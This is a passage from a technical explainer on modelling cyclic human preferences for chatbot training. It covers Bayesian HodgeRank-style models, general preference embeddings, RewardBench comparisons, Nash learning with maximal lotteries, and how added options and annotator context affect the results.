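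Okahara and colleagues do this with a Bayesian model based on the same split into potential and cyclic parts as HodgeRank:

ℓ(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a,b) + x(a,b)·β.

Here c is the cyclic part. The optional last term covers measured features of the pairing, such as a difference between the two items that affects the result. The effect of these features may also be partly cyclic, so they can help explain why a cycle occurs.

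In the three-item example without such features, the model matches all three probabilities, given enough data, because the cyclic term accounts for the differences that the scores cannot fit. The scores are the least-squares scores, so ranking the items by score alone would still put B first.

If people compare every pair often enough, these scores do not depend on how often they compare each pair. Each score is the item's average log odds against the whole pool, up to a constant. The scores still depend on which items are in the pool. With only A and B, A scores 0.405 higher than B, but adding C puts B ahead by 0.259.

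For N items, the cyclic term has (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 free parameters, or 4,851 for a hundred items. Together with the scores, that makes one parameter per pair, so without further assumptions the model would reproduce the observed win rates, including their noise. Okahara and colleagues use a "horseshoe" prior, which shrinks small cyclic effects strongly towards zero but leaves large ones mostly intact. The estimate for a pair that nobody has compared depends heavily on this prior.

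Besides scores, the model estimates the probability that the data satisfy each grade of stochastic transitivity, and it produces a graph with an arrow for every pair whose direction is credible. With enough data from the three-item example, the arrows would run from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. This gives the order A, B, C, even though the scores would rank B first.

Okahara and colleagues tested the model on simulations and on two datasets of dominance contests between animals, not on human judgements. The model estimates scores and cyclic effects only for a fixed list of items, so it can't score a new chatbot response without an assumption about how text relates to those scores and effects.

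### Embeddings that can represent cycles

A neural network can predict preferences between new responses without giving each one a score. The simplest way is to give it two responses together and have it output the probability that one is preferred to the other. But comparing every pair among 64 responses would then take 2,016 evaluations, and the result may depend on which response comes first. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by processing each response once and representing it as a list of numbers, called an embedding.

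With two numbers per response, the log odds are

ℓ(a,b) = x(a) y(b) − y(a) x(b).

Swapping a and b flips the sign, as it should. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x(a) − x(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model with x as the score.

Arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle can represent a cycle, with one arrow for each response. The formula then equals the sine of the angle from a anticlockwise to b, so a response beats everything in the half-circle anticlockwise from its own arrow. Arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° form a rock–paper–scissors cycle, in which each one beats the next. Multiplying the formula by 0.47 makes each of these majorities 60%. When all the arrows are close together, the sine is nearly proportional to the angle between them, so the angle behaves like an ordinary score.

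Longer embeddings add up several such circles, and the network sets each circle's weight according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough embedding can represent any table of log odds. Preference functions that change sign when the options swap are older than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them to a generalisation of expected utility theory that allows cycles.

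Two numbers per item are enough for the three-item example if the arrows can have any length. For instance, (1, 0) for A, (4.91, 0.405) for B and (0, 0.405) for C reproduce all three log odds. But Zhang and colleagues fix the length at 1 to keep training stable. With two numbers per item, this limits the log odds of B over C to twice those of A over B and A over C, and in the example they are almost five times as large. Four numbers per item are enough even at length 1, because the second pair can take up whatever length the first pair doesn't use.

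Zhang and colleagues first tested the general preference model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated on attributes such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of comparisons correctly on all four cyclic datasets, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50.0% to 62.9% correctly. This confirms that the model can learn cycles, but its advantage was almost guaranteed, since a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right.

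The evidence from ordinary data is mixed. RewardBench checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. In RewardBench 2, a later and harder benchmark, the model usually has to find the best of four. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, used the second benchmark to compare the same kinds of model with a hybrid of their own, which adds a Bradley–Terry score to the embedding:

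| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

The ranges cover different embedding sizes. The general preference model's clear lead on the first benchmark disappears on the second. The hybrid's lead is small, and removing one of its components raised a Llama version from 70.7% to 71.3%, so differences of this size may not mean much. These benchmarks are also a weak test of how models handle cycles, because they mostly test whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones, which is possible in principle with an ordinary score.

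Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to tune a chatbot and had GPT-4-turbo compare its answers with a fixed set of answers. After three rounds of training, general preference models gave higher win rates than Bradley–Terry models in all four comparisons. But they led to longer answers, and after a correction for length their win rates were lower in all four. In one comparison, the general preference model's win rate fell from 45.6% to 36.1% with the correction, while the Bradley–Terry model's fell from 42.1% to 40.0%.

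Huang and colleagues prove that the embedding also cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. In two dimensions it never can, because a response beats only those in one half-circle, and the three members of a cycle never fit into one. More dimensions make it possible for some cycles, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which it remains impossible. Their hybrid avoids this because its cyclic part is bounded, so a high enough score outweighs it.

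In the hybrid, the score would match the potential part of the log odds only if the embeddings averaged zero. In one trained model, they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which suggests that they had captured some of the ordinary ranking, so a developer can't treat the hybrid's score as a clean measure of overall quality. Even if the score matched the potential part exactly, it would put B first in the three-item example, as it does in the model by Okahara and colleagues.

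### Choosing a policy that no other policy beats

A model of pairwise preferences doesn't tell a developer which response the chatbot should give, especially if the preferences form a cycle. Nash learning answers this by choosing the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of Σ π(a) p(a,b) π′(b), summed over all a and b.

Any policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so its minimum win rate can't be above 50%. The best policy reaches 50%, which means no other policy beats it on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, this policy is the same as a maximal lottery, a voting rule that chooses among candidates at random with suitable probabilities. Their proof allows for indifferent annotators, as long as they choose at random.

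In the three-item example, the solution is always to generate A. This policy wins 50% of its comparisons against itself and 60% against B or C. A policy that generates A with probability t wins 0.5t + 0.4(1 − t) of its comparisons against A, which is below 50% unless t = 1. The solution therefore puts all the probability on A, the majority's choice, although A's average win rate is lower than B's.

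When majorities form a cycle, the solution is a mixture. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, X beats Y and Y beats Z by 14 points more than an even split, and Z beats X by 5. In a cycle of three, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Item | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 14 points | 42% |
| Y | 5 points | 15% |
| Z | 14 points | 42% |

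On average, the mixture ties with a policy that always generates X. It loses 14 points whenever it generates Y and gains 5 whenever it generates Z, and these balance because 0.15 × 14 equals 0.42 × 5, apart from rounding. It also ties with a policy that always generates Y or one that always generates Z. If the majorities were all the same size, the mixture would generate each item a third of the time.

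Like Borda scores, maximal lotteries ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another, beyond the size of the majority. They can also change abruptly. A maximal lottery would generate only A if people chose A over B 51% of the time, but only B if they chose A 49% of the time, a difference that sampling error could easily produce. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual.

Nash learning also needs a preference model that gives reliable probabilities for every pair of responses the policy might generate. If that model is Bradley–Terry, Nash learning loses its advantage over RLHF. In the three-item example, the fitted probability that people choose B over A is 53%, so Nash learning would generate only B. To get a different result from the one RLHF gives, a developer has to combine Nash learning with a model that can represent the actual comparison probabilities.

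### Added options and context

Given accurate probabilities, Nash learning avoids many of the effects that added options have on a Bradley–Terry fit. Adding a response doesn't change the solution if the current policy wins at least half of its comparisons against that response, because no policy then beats the current one. Adding C to a pool of A and B therefore has no effect, however badly C does against B. Exact duplicates don't matter either, so if a developer duplicates Z, the two copies share Z's 42%.

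The solution can change when the new response beats the current policy. Suppose the pool contains only A and B, and the policy generates only A. A developer then adds D, which people choose over A 55% of the time but over B only 30% of the time. The policy now generates A 57% of the time, B 14% and D 29%. B's share rises from zero, although people's choices between A and B haven't changed. This is more defensible than the reversal in the Bradley–Terry fit, because people choose D over A more often than not, which is a reason to reconsider A.

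None of these models helps if an added option changes what annotators choose, because they all take the choice probabilities as given. In Simonson's apartment problem, Nash learning would favor neither apartment if its data came from students who read about only those two, but would always pick the nearer one if the data came from students who also read about the unavailable third.

An influence that favours one response directly can be worse, because Nash learning turns a small majority into a certainty. In the earlier example where an attractive format outweighs better content, people choose the better response 43% of the time, but without a KL penalty the trained policy would never generate it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, asking whether showing people pairs of sentences can reveal their preferences at all. They note that an answer suited to a comedy show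 may be wrong for a workplace.

A more flexible model can't remove an influence that the data don't identify, but developers can record some of the context. For example, if they know which instruction applied to each comparison in the HH-RLHF data, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option. They propose DPL for cases where nobody recorded the context, such as when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.
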